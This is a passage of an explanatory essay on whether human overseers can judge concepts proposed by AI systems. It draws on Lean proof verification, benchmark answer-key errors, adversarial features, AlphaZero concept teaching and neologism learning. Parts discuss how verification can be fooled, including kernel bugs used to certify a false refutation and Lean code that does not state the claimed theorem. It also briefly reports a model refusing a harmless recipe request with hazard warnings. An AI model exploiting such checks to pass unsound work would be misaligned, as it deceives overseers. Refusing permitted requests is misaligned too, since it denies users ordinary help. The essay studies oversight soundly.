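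Cao and Yang suggest that AI systems should keep some apparently useless concepts until a use appears, much as curiosity-driven researchers do. Keeping a concept takes few resources, and the sleeping beauties show that such concepts sometimes prove useful later. But an overseer has to decide whether to act on the concept now, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of later success is a poor reason to do so.

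Overseers also take a risk when they accept a standard introduced with the concept it is meant to test. Supporters of N-rays treated people as competent observers only if they could see the rays, so no failure to see them could count against the theory. If an AI system proposes both a new quantity and the test for it, an overseer should ask what result would count against the quantity.

### What one good test lets through

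Even with a known standard and an accurate test, most concepts that pass may be false. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 concepts, of which 20 are real, and the test passes 90% of the real ones and 5% of the rest. It then passes 18 real concepts and 49 false ones, so only 18 of the 67 that pass (27%) are real.

A second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would pass, on average, 16.2 of the 18 real concepts and 2.45 of the 49 false ones. About 87% of the concepts that passed both tests would then be real, but the two tests together would have rejected nearly four of the original 20 real concepts.

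The gain from a second test depends on its errors being independent of the first test's. Suppose a share s of the 49 false concepts passed because of a fault that both tests share, such as a contaminated sample. Those will pass again, and the others will pass 5% of the time, which leaves 49(s + 0.05(1 − s)) false concepts.

| Share of false passes due to a common fault | False concepts left | Survivors that are real |
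|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 87% |
| 10% | 7.1 | 70% |
| 20% | 11.8 | 58% |
| 50% | 25.7 | 39% |
| 100% | 49 | 25% |

In the last row, two tests do slightly worse than one, because the second removes some real concepts and no false ones. Polywater was a similar case. Many laboratories made it, and each success looked like a confirmation, but they all condensed water in narrow glass or quartz tubes. The table suggests that a cheap test with a different weakness may be worth more than an expensive one with the same weakness.

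### When the answer key is wrong

An overseer can also reject a correct answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics with definite answers, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. The graders had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

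The same problem affects several tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine 250 questions from four widely used physics benchmarks. Graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol on these questions. The physicists judged that the model was at fault on 12, that the question or its official answer was defective on 143, and that the grading had failed to recognise a correct answer on the other 95. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key listed √6P/18, which is equal to it.

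Once a system makes fewer mistakes than the people who write the answer key, a disagreement between the system and the key is more likely to come from an error in the key. If the key is wrong on 6% of questions and the system on 2%, and their errors are independent, then when exactly one of them is wrong, it is the key about three quarters of the time. An overseer who always sides with the key would be wrong in most of those cases.

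That does not mean overseers should defer to the system. Chandra and colleagues discovered the faulty solutions because Astra disagreed with them, and Ansari and colleagues chose those 250 questions because the model had apparently failed them. If a model and an answer key made the same mistake, the answer would be marked correct and the error would not be found this way. Physicists could also settle the disagreements by redoing a calculation in terms they all understood. The battery company's engineers, by contrast, have no answer key for K.

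### More concepts for the same laboratories

AI systems can now propose candidates much faster than laboratories can test them. Claude's agents found the enzyme system ART in a 21-hour search, but more than a month after Anthropic announced it, nobody knew what it did. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate can cost almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Faster generation helps more in mathematics, because a system can try many candidates and discard the failures.

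In the second, it mostly makes the queue longer. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 concepts like those above every year, and a laboratory can test 50. After three years 2,850 are waiting, and the last of them will wait 57 years. A cheap first test would cut each year's 1,000 to 67, but the queue would still grow by 17 a year. If the laboratory chose its 50 at random from the full 1,000, it would pick one real concept on average.

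The extra proposals may also be less likely to be real. If a tenfold increase to 10,000 concepts brings only 50 real ones, the screening test passes 45 real concepts and about 498 false ones, and the share that are real falls from 27% to about 8%. A better system could raise that share instead, and AI can speed up tests that consist of calculation. It has less effect on tests that depend on events in the world. Marshall and his colleagues had to follow their patients for twelve months to see whether the ulcers came back, and more hypotheses would not have shortened that period.

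## Checking a concept by its consequences in familiar terms

The argument that human overseers cannot evaluate an AI's new concepts assumes that nobody can evaluate a concept without possessing it. Mathematics has the clearest counterexamples, because mathematicians can sometimes prove that adding a new term does not change which statements in the old terms are provable.

### New terms that cannot change old results

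Call a whole number "zor" if dividing it by 4 leaves a remainder of 0 or 1. Every square is zor, because an even number 2k has the square 4k², with remainder 0, and an odd number 2k + 1 has the square 4(k² + k) + 1, with remainder 1. Dividing 1,000,003 by 4 leaves a remainder of 3, so 1,000,003 is not zor and can't be a square.

The conclusion does not mention "zor". A reader could replace the word with its definition throughout the proof and get a slightly longer proof in ordinary arithmetic. Logicians call arithmetic with "zor" a conservative extension of arithmetic without it, meaning that any statement in the old terms that can be proved using "zor" can also be proved without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as one of two traditional requirements on a definition. The other, eliminability, requires every statement that contains the new term to be provably equivalent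 to one that doesn't. A definition that meets both requirements can add a concept to the language without adding any theorems in the old terms.

Even a term that can't be translated into familiar ones may be conservative, meaning that any familiar statement proved with it can also be proved without it. One version of set theory extends the standard axioms, known as ZFC, with "classes", which are collections that may be too big to be sets. Many statements about classes have no equivalent that mentions only sets. Yet logicians have proved that every theorem about sets that uses classes also has a proof without them, though it may be enormously longer. Someone who doesn't know what a class is can therefore trust those theorems.

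New axioms are more dangerous than new definitions. Because 5 is a zor number, adding the axiom "every zor number is a square" would imply that 5 is a square. A reader can ignore the new terms in a proof only if they know that the terms were introduced by definition, or that someone has shown the extra axioms to be conservative, meaning that they prove nothing new in the familiar terms.

### What Lean settles

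Lean, the proof assistant that checked the Riemann proof, can do this bookkeeping. It is designed around a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). Lean can also list every axiom that a theorem depends on. If the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, even strange definitions inside the proof cannot have made a false conclusion provable.

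The definitions in the theorem's statement still matter, because they determine what the theorem means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that helps mathematicians learn Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

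An expert would spot that in two lines of code. A correct statement of the theorem is about as short, so a human reader has very little to check, even though Anthropic's formal proof runs to 13 million lines. Other statements are much longer. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's main library does not yet contain.

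Axiom, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The crucial definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He or she thought the proof's existence was by far the strongest evidence that the Lean statement is right.

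That evidence is stronger than it sounds, because if one definition described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and presumably unprovable. But the proof would not expose a definition that was too loose, because the theorem would be easier to prove if many other groups also fitted the definition of one sporadic group.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a procedure for checking proofs from a source that may be trying to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among these. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement, with its definitions, in a separate file. A program then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, and runs the proof through several independently written kernels. The trusted person needs to understand the statement but not the proof.

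Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving numbers or tripling them and adding one. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) reports that the refutation exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and that an independent checker called Nanoda also failed to detect the error. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026), Lean's developers responded by adding con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, provided that set theory is consistent. They also added a version in another programming language, because the two are unlikely to share a compiler bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says that people used the new kernel on the Riemann proof, and that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked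 to.

Lean's logic also assumes slightly more than ZFC. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that a statement about whole numbers and sets of them is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in ZFC plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, a very large kind of infinity. Lean is therefore not a conservative extension of ZFC, although few mathematicians would worry about the difference.

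### OpenAI's manuscripts and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts reported results on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code, which would very probably have exposed the error.

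Around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more than it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have trusted a theorem that the code did not cover.

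A paper may lack a Lean proof even when its concepts are familiar, because familiar ideas such as "this program runs quickly" can be among the hardest to formalise. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a step that uses only simple bit operations. It was so obviously fast to compute that he did not mention it when he wrote up the proof, but showing this formally in Lean is very complicated.

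One of the most important results that OpenAI released that month concerned 3-SAT. This problem gives a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, each of the form "at least one of these three holds", and asks whether some assignment satisfies them all. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, said that there is some constant c > 0 for which every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is

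2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c, and the hypothesis is false. OpenAI also released a Lean proof with a slightly weaker bound. Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". He knew exactly what the hypothesis meant, so he could accept its refutation before working through the ideas behind it.

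A correct statement in familiar terms can still suggest consequences that nobody has proved. The bound describes what happens as n grows without limit. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a formula with a million variables would be about 0.97n, hardly better than trying every assignment. Under the same assumptions, the exponent would not fall to half of n until n had 78 digits. The algorithm also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Researchers had proved that many other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true. Those proofs remain valid but no longer give a reason to think the problems are hard, though Fortnow points out that they may be hard anyway.

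### Checking a proof and grasping its idea

People could check proofs without understanding them long before Lean. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 1985, as a new graduate student, he spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and Fortnow had none. He says he only really understood the result years later, after he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

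So the premise fails when the question is whether a theorem is true, but it is more plausible when the question is whether a new term is worth having. Lean accepts any well-formed definition, including "zor". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), mathematicians who work on formal proof, warn against calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible, because doing it badly will more likely than not cause lasting damage. Every result in a badly formalised library could be correct even if its definitions were clumsy to build on.

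Better evidence of a concept's worth comes from what other people do with it. Within days of the 3-SAT result, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that the method also improves a general result about simulating one kind of computing machine on another. This kind of reuse counts in a concept's favor under Cao and Yang's compression test, but the people who found it had first worked through the ideas.

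### Predictions that an overseer can score

Unlike "zor", K, the battery company's unexplained number, comes with an extra claim about the world, the law that cells with a high K tend to fail. This law is useful to the engineers because it leads to predictions in familiar terms that they could not make before. The network that defines K cannot, as a definition, tell them anything new about batteries. Useful scientific concepts usually come with such claims, and somebody has to test them because logic cannot show that they are harmless.

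Sealed forecasts can test a concept without anyone having to understand it. Biologists have run a contest that works this way, CASP, since 1994. The organisers give competitors the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, and assessors later compare each predicted shape with the measured one. DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018, and the assessors did not need to know how its network represented a protein to score its predictions.

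Suppose that 5% of the company's cells fail within a year, and the system picks out 100 untested cells with a high K. If K were unrelated to failure, about five of them would fail. Chance alone would produce twenty or more failures less than once in a million trials, so that result would be convincing even if K was the best of a thousand candidates.

The engineers should then ask whether K adds anything to what they already measure. If K is high mostly in cells with high internal resistance, they could have found the same cells with a cheap meter. To check, they could pair cells that match in age, resistance and capacity but differ in K, and count how often the one with the higher K fails first.

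A successful prediction that isn't luck may still come from an artefact in the data. Machine learning researchers usually test a model on held-out data, examples that they set aside before training. This shows whether the model has only memorised its training examples, but not whether it relies on a quirk that the held-out examples share. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from another, and a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. A network trained on images from both did well on held-out images from the same two hospitals, partly because it recognised the hospital, and did noticeably worse on images from a third.

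### Image features that people cannot see

Around 2014, researchers discovered that they could make a network misclassify an image with great confidence by changing it too slightly for people to notice. In a well-known case, a network labelled a panda a "gibbon". Most researchers treated these adversarial examples as bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued that the networks were responding to patterns that really do help predict the labels.

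"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an opponent makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

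A made-up example shows how a feature can be accurate, invisible and fragile at once. Suppose each image consists of 3,072 colour values, and each value averages +0.02 in pictures of cats and −0.02 in pictures of dogs, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Nobody would see the difference. But the sum of the values averages about +61 for cats and −61 for dogs, with a standard deviation of about 55, so its sign gives the right animal about 87% of the time. If an opponent lowers every value in the cat pictures by 0.04, the sign will be wrong for about 87% of them, even though they will still look like cats.

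To test the idea on real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and then relabelled it as that class. A picture that people still saw as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the new labels at random, the network got about 63% right on a standard set with ten classes, where guessing would get 10%.

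In a harder version, every image of one class got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible shapes would have labeled real dogs as cats and scored close to zero. The actual network scored about 44%, so the invisible patterns must have carried over to real photographs. This is strong evidence that they were not noise in one training set.

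In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) asked whether features are real because they are useful for prediction. He compares them with known artefacts that are also useful for prediction. A viewer can use a lens flare to tell roughly where the sun is, but the camera produces the flare. In the Gibbs phenomenon, another of his examples, a sum of waves that approximates a sharp edge overshoots by about 9% of the jump, however many waves are used. The overshoot reliably marks an edge, but the object itself has no such bump. Both patterns appear in held-out data as regularly as in training data, so the usual checks cannot distinguish them from features of the world.

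Buckner also connects the question to Goodman's "grue". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine suggested that people can put some trust in the groupings that strike them as natural, because evolution favoured ancestors who noticed useful similarities. Buckner points out that this does not show that other groupings are useless for prediction. If some of the invisible features are real, ignoring them may make a science less predictive, but relying on them may give people no sense of understanding.

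Later work suggests that there is no single answer for all of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates non-robust features that are tied to visible ones from those that are artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested both robust and non-robust features on networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image. The robust features carried over well but the non-robust ones were much less useful, so the paper concludes that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that suit one style of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples use no predictive features and instead exploit blind spots in a particular network.

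The 2023 result is the most relevant to K because it was obtained with a different learning method from the one that had found the features. Changing the method comes closer to independent access than adding another batch of photographs would. The engineers could likewise train a different kind of system on different measurements and see whether anything like K appears again.

They could also test whether lowering K prevents failures. Changing a non-robust feature in a picture changes the network's answer but does not turn the dog into a cat. A new battery design might similarly lower K without making the cells safer, even if K had predicted failures perfectly in the old design. The company could build cells to both designs, treat them alike and count the failures. If the redesign halved the failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, about 900 cells of each design would give an 80% chance of detecting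 the difference at the usual statistical threshold. If several unrelated ways of lowering K all reduced failures, K or something closely tied to it would probably be a cause of failure.

### Consequences that nobody stated

These methods work best for judging whether K predicts failures, and for that judgement the premise is false. They also help in judging whether K is a kind or an artefact if the engineers vary the factory, the instruments and the learning method, although accurate predictions alone do not establish what produces the observations. They show little about whether K is worth adopting. They can check the new design's safety only against the overseer's list of what could go wrong, and some items on it, such as a fire in one pack in ten million, are too rare to test directly.

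An overseer can also leave an important consequence off the list. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated a new refrigerant, a chlorofluorocarbon, by inhaling some and using it to blow out a candle. Older refrigerants had poisoned people or caught fire, and chlorofluorocarbons did neither. The tests were sound, and the gases went into refrigerators and spray cans for decades. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Scientists in 1930 already knew that ozone blocks ultraviolet light, but nobody had thought to ask how the new gases would affect ozone.

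Understanding a concept can help people think of such questions. In 1953 the logician William Craig proved, roughly, that for any formal theory with new terms there is another theory without them that has the same consequences in the old terms, which seems to make the new terms unnecessary. The philosopher Carl Hempel replied in 1958 that scientists also use theoretical terms to make guesses that do not follow logically from what they know, and that Craig's substitute theory does not support those guesses. A chemist who understood K might suspect that charging a battery quickly in cold weather would raise K, and test this. An engineer with only a list of K's successful forecasts would have no particular reason to run that test.

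## Teaching people a concept learned by a machine

The argument against human oversight also assumes that people cannot come to understand a concept like K within the available time and budget. A few researchers have tested this assumption by trying to teach people something a machine had learned.

### What people know and what machines know

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures the problem as two overlapping circles, H for the concepts that people have and M for those that a machine has. H − M is what only people know, and M − H is what only the machine knows. In *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), a talk at a workshop on AI alignment, Kim explained that the same problem can arise between two people. The Korean word "jeong" means an affection that is more than liking, less than love, never romantic, and slow to grow. Kim can say that in a sentence, but thinks that a listener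 would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to truly understand the word.

Kim puts AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol in M − H. There is also good evidence that M and H overlap. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, found that many human chess concepts could be decoded from AlphaZero's network, although AlphaZero had learned only by playing against itself.

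The diagram treats each concept as something people either have or lack. Hewitt and colleagues, who include Kim, expect that even concepts in the overlap would differ between people and machines on close inspection. Their example is a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network that tracks fairly well whether a text is positive or negative. They would give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human idea of sentiment in ways nobody has identified. The diagram also puts every machine-only concept in one region, whether it is easy for people to learn or impossible. Kim does not expect people to learn all of M, because there is too much of it and some may be impossible to understand.

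### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts in M − H, those known to the machine but not to humans, and tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores likely continuations. The researchers collected positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions probably involved something that AlphaZero had learned late.

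For each position, the search gives the line of play that AlphaZero chose and some worse lines that it rejected. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, called activations. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a rejected one. The researchers then looked for a list of weights v, of the same length, that would

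minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The condition requires the weighted sum of the activations to be at least as high along the chosen line as along the rejected one. If a plan aims to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the total size of the weights, sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. Setting all of them to zero would meet the condition as printed, so in practice the calculation must require some positive gap between the two sums. The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it without getting stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

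Each v was a candidate concept, but many candidates stood for ideas that players already had, or fitted only one position. The researchers therefore applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one in less than a fifth of the positions that exemplified the concept, trained this "student" on some of those positions, and tested it on others. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

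The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed v more accurately than the human ones did, no matter how many patterns the researchers used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

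The novelty score is a reasonable proxy, but it compares games rather than ideas, so a plan that grandmasters knew well could look new if they seldom reached positions where it worked.

### Four grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's calculated lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, gives the raw scores without names.

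| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 44% in the preprint; 7 of 15 (47%) in the journal |

One grandmaster seems to have learned a concept that involves provoking a weakness before carrying out a plan. In an opening position, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and in one continuation this made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. With another concept, which involved valuing space above material, a player found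 AlphaZero's move before the teaching but not in a new position after it. The player rejected the right move because Black could then hold on to an extra pawn.

All four players improved, but the samples are small. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. Without the first grandmaster, they went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. Counted by concept, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with that pattern of rises and falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual standard error across 13 concepts cannot be below about 0.32. The gain would still be up to 2.7 standard errors, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the players changed.

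The experiment had no human control group. The student network had trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero lines and then took the same test. The players may therefore have learned only that the answer was likely to be a strange move. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that top players look for strange moves anyway. That may be true, but it would have been easy to add a control by having each player also solve puzzles for a concept that only the others had studied.

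The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so it measured whether players learned from the machine, not whether what they learned was true. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, and received no points. If AlphaZero had been wrong about a position, a player who copied the mistake would have scored a point. This matters little in chess, where AlphaZero is far stronger than any person and anyone can check a plan by playing it out. It would matter a great deal for K, because engineers could learn to reproduce K's readings perfectly even if K only tracked the test chamber.

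The filters limit the result even more. The researchers chose concepts that another network could learn from a few examples, then found that people could also learn some of them from a few examples. This shows that M − H contains something teachable, but not how much of it is teachable. An overseer cannot discard 98% of the candidates and keep the easy ones, because they need to understand whichever concept led to the recommendation.

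"Alien" seems too strong a word for the chess concepts, which Hewitt and colleagues describe as "alien, but learnable". After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster explained the bishop move in ordinary chess terms, as a way to draw out a pawn that White could attack later. The idea combined familiar elements in a new way. The study is therefore evidence about teaching concepts close to human ones to people who had spent their lives on chess.

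### A game and a photograph of the eye

In a larger experiment that did have a control group, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations*) paid 1,155 people to play a game in which they made ten moves through a network and won or lost points on each move. Players who always took the best immediate reward earned at most 2,000 points. Players who accepted three early losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 each and earn up to 2,650. People dislike early losses, and none of the 195 in the first round found the better strategy. A simple learning program found it after a few minutes of training.

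The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. From the second generation on, each person used the previous generation's scores to choose a player to learn from, without knowing whether that player was a machine. They watched and copied four solutions, then played new networks on their own.

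In nine of the 15 groups that had started with machines, people were still using the strategy in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. In the other six, it appeared for a while and then died out. In the all-human groups, one player in 600 discovered it, and four others learned it from that player. The median participant finished in under 14 minutes. Unlike the chess study, this one also scored people by the points they won, so the measured benefit did not depend on a machine's evaluation.

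This experiment is strong evidence that people can learn, use and pass on a strategy they would hardly ever have found themselves. But anyone can understand the strategy, "accept losses early", without learning a new concept. Players were just not inclined to try it. The researchers had also tuned the game. In pilot versions with long, exact sequences of moves, people could not learn the strategy or pass it on, and in simpler versions they found it without help.

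Outside the laboratory, people have learned from some AI systems but not others. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that Go players have improved significantly since AlphaGo. By contrast, they write, AlphaFold has not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

Doctors have learned to recognise differences between male and female eyes in photographs of the retina. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) reports that a network trained on nearly 1.8 million images, given one retina of each sex, picks out the male one about 97% of the time, while eye specialists ordinarily do no better than chance. The Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* describes a study in which a team led by Ipek Oruc trained a network on this task, worked out which features separated male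 from female eyes, and taught 26 ophthalmologists to recognise them. The ophthalmologists started at chance, no better than 31 people without medical training, and improved greatly.

Here too, the standard was the patient's recorded sex, not the network's output. This is the closest of the three cases to what K's overseers would want, since experts learned to see for themselves something that a machine had detected first. It was also an easy case, because the features were visible once someone had pointed them out, and "male" and "female" needed no explaining.

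### New words for a language model

None of these studies gave the learners a word for what they were learning. Hewitt and colleagues propose doing so with a method they call neologism learning. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers add an invented word to the vocabulary and train only its embedding, using requests such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word, paired with answers that have the intended property. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

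A trained word can convey a concept from humans to a model or from the model to humans. In February 2025, Hewitt and colleagues trained one word to convey a human requirement about length to the model, and another to capture the model's own idea of a good answer. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in the model's sense, the model refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The model tended to give refusals some of its lowest scores.

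That October, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) went further in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* and asked the model what its new words meant. They used Gemma, a small open model from Google, and the words stood for seven simple properties of answers, such as being short, flattering or wrong. Gemma had never seen a description of any of the words, but it could still describe the one for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

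A model can make up a definition as easily as anything else, so the researchers devised a check called plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the request with the model's own description of it, and measured how far the answers changed. If b is the model's usual score for a property, d its score in the training examples and x the score with the description, the description closes

(x − b) / (d − b)

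of the gap. The researchers tested the new word, a long description, and single words that the model had offered as synonyms.

| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
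| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well, but a stronger model, Gemini, produced them by summarising Gemma's replies to twelve questions. If those replies were themselves short or flattering, Gemini could have inferred the property from their style. The researchers suspect this happened with "like".

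Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. People would be unlikely to guess what a "lack answer" is, but when the researchers asked Gemma for one, its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini had not been part of the training, but the word also cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu was little more than a list of ingredients followed by "Repeat." Hewitt and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms. "Detailed", a sensible synonym for the word that produced long answers, made Gemma's answers slightly shorter, though its usual answers were already nearly 800 words long and could perhaps not get much longer.

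The "lack" example shows a limit of plug-in evaluation. The method can show that a description has the right effect on a model, which is real evidence about the model, but not that the description means anything to a person. An overseer who read that the mystery word meant "lack" would not understand the concept any better, even though the statement is true and tested.

People also already understood all seven properties, so the researchers could tell when a description was right. That is a sensible way to test a new method, but K's engineers would have nothing to compare the description with. The nearest thing to a machine concept in the October paper was a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property nobody can see by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, against 28% when it had five examples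 to imitate. The concept had passed from one machine to another, but the paper does not report whether any person could learn it.

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on a different model. A new word for short answers closed about 95% of the gap, and one for answers suited to children closed about 69%. Plain instructions did as well for short answers and better for children's answers, at 86%, so an invented word adds little when people can already say what they want. When a request used both new words, the score for suiting children fell to 23%. When asked what the children's word meant, the model sometimes replied with more invented words, including "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand.

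### Telling whether someone has grasped a concept

"Poornessily" came with a clear explanation, which is a good reason not to treat clear explanations as proof. People are easily satisfied by clear explanations too. In 2018 Kim and others examined heat maps meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's answer. They made maps for a trained network and for the same network with its weights replaced by random numbers, and could hardly tell the two apart. During the 2023 talk, Kim showed the audience both maps, swapped them, and remarked that nobody had noticed the swap.

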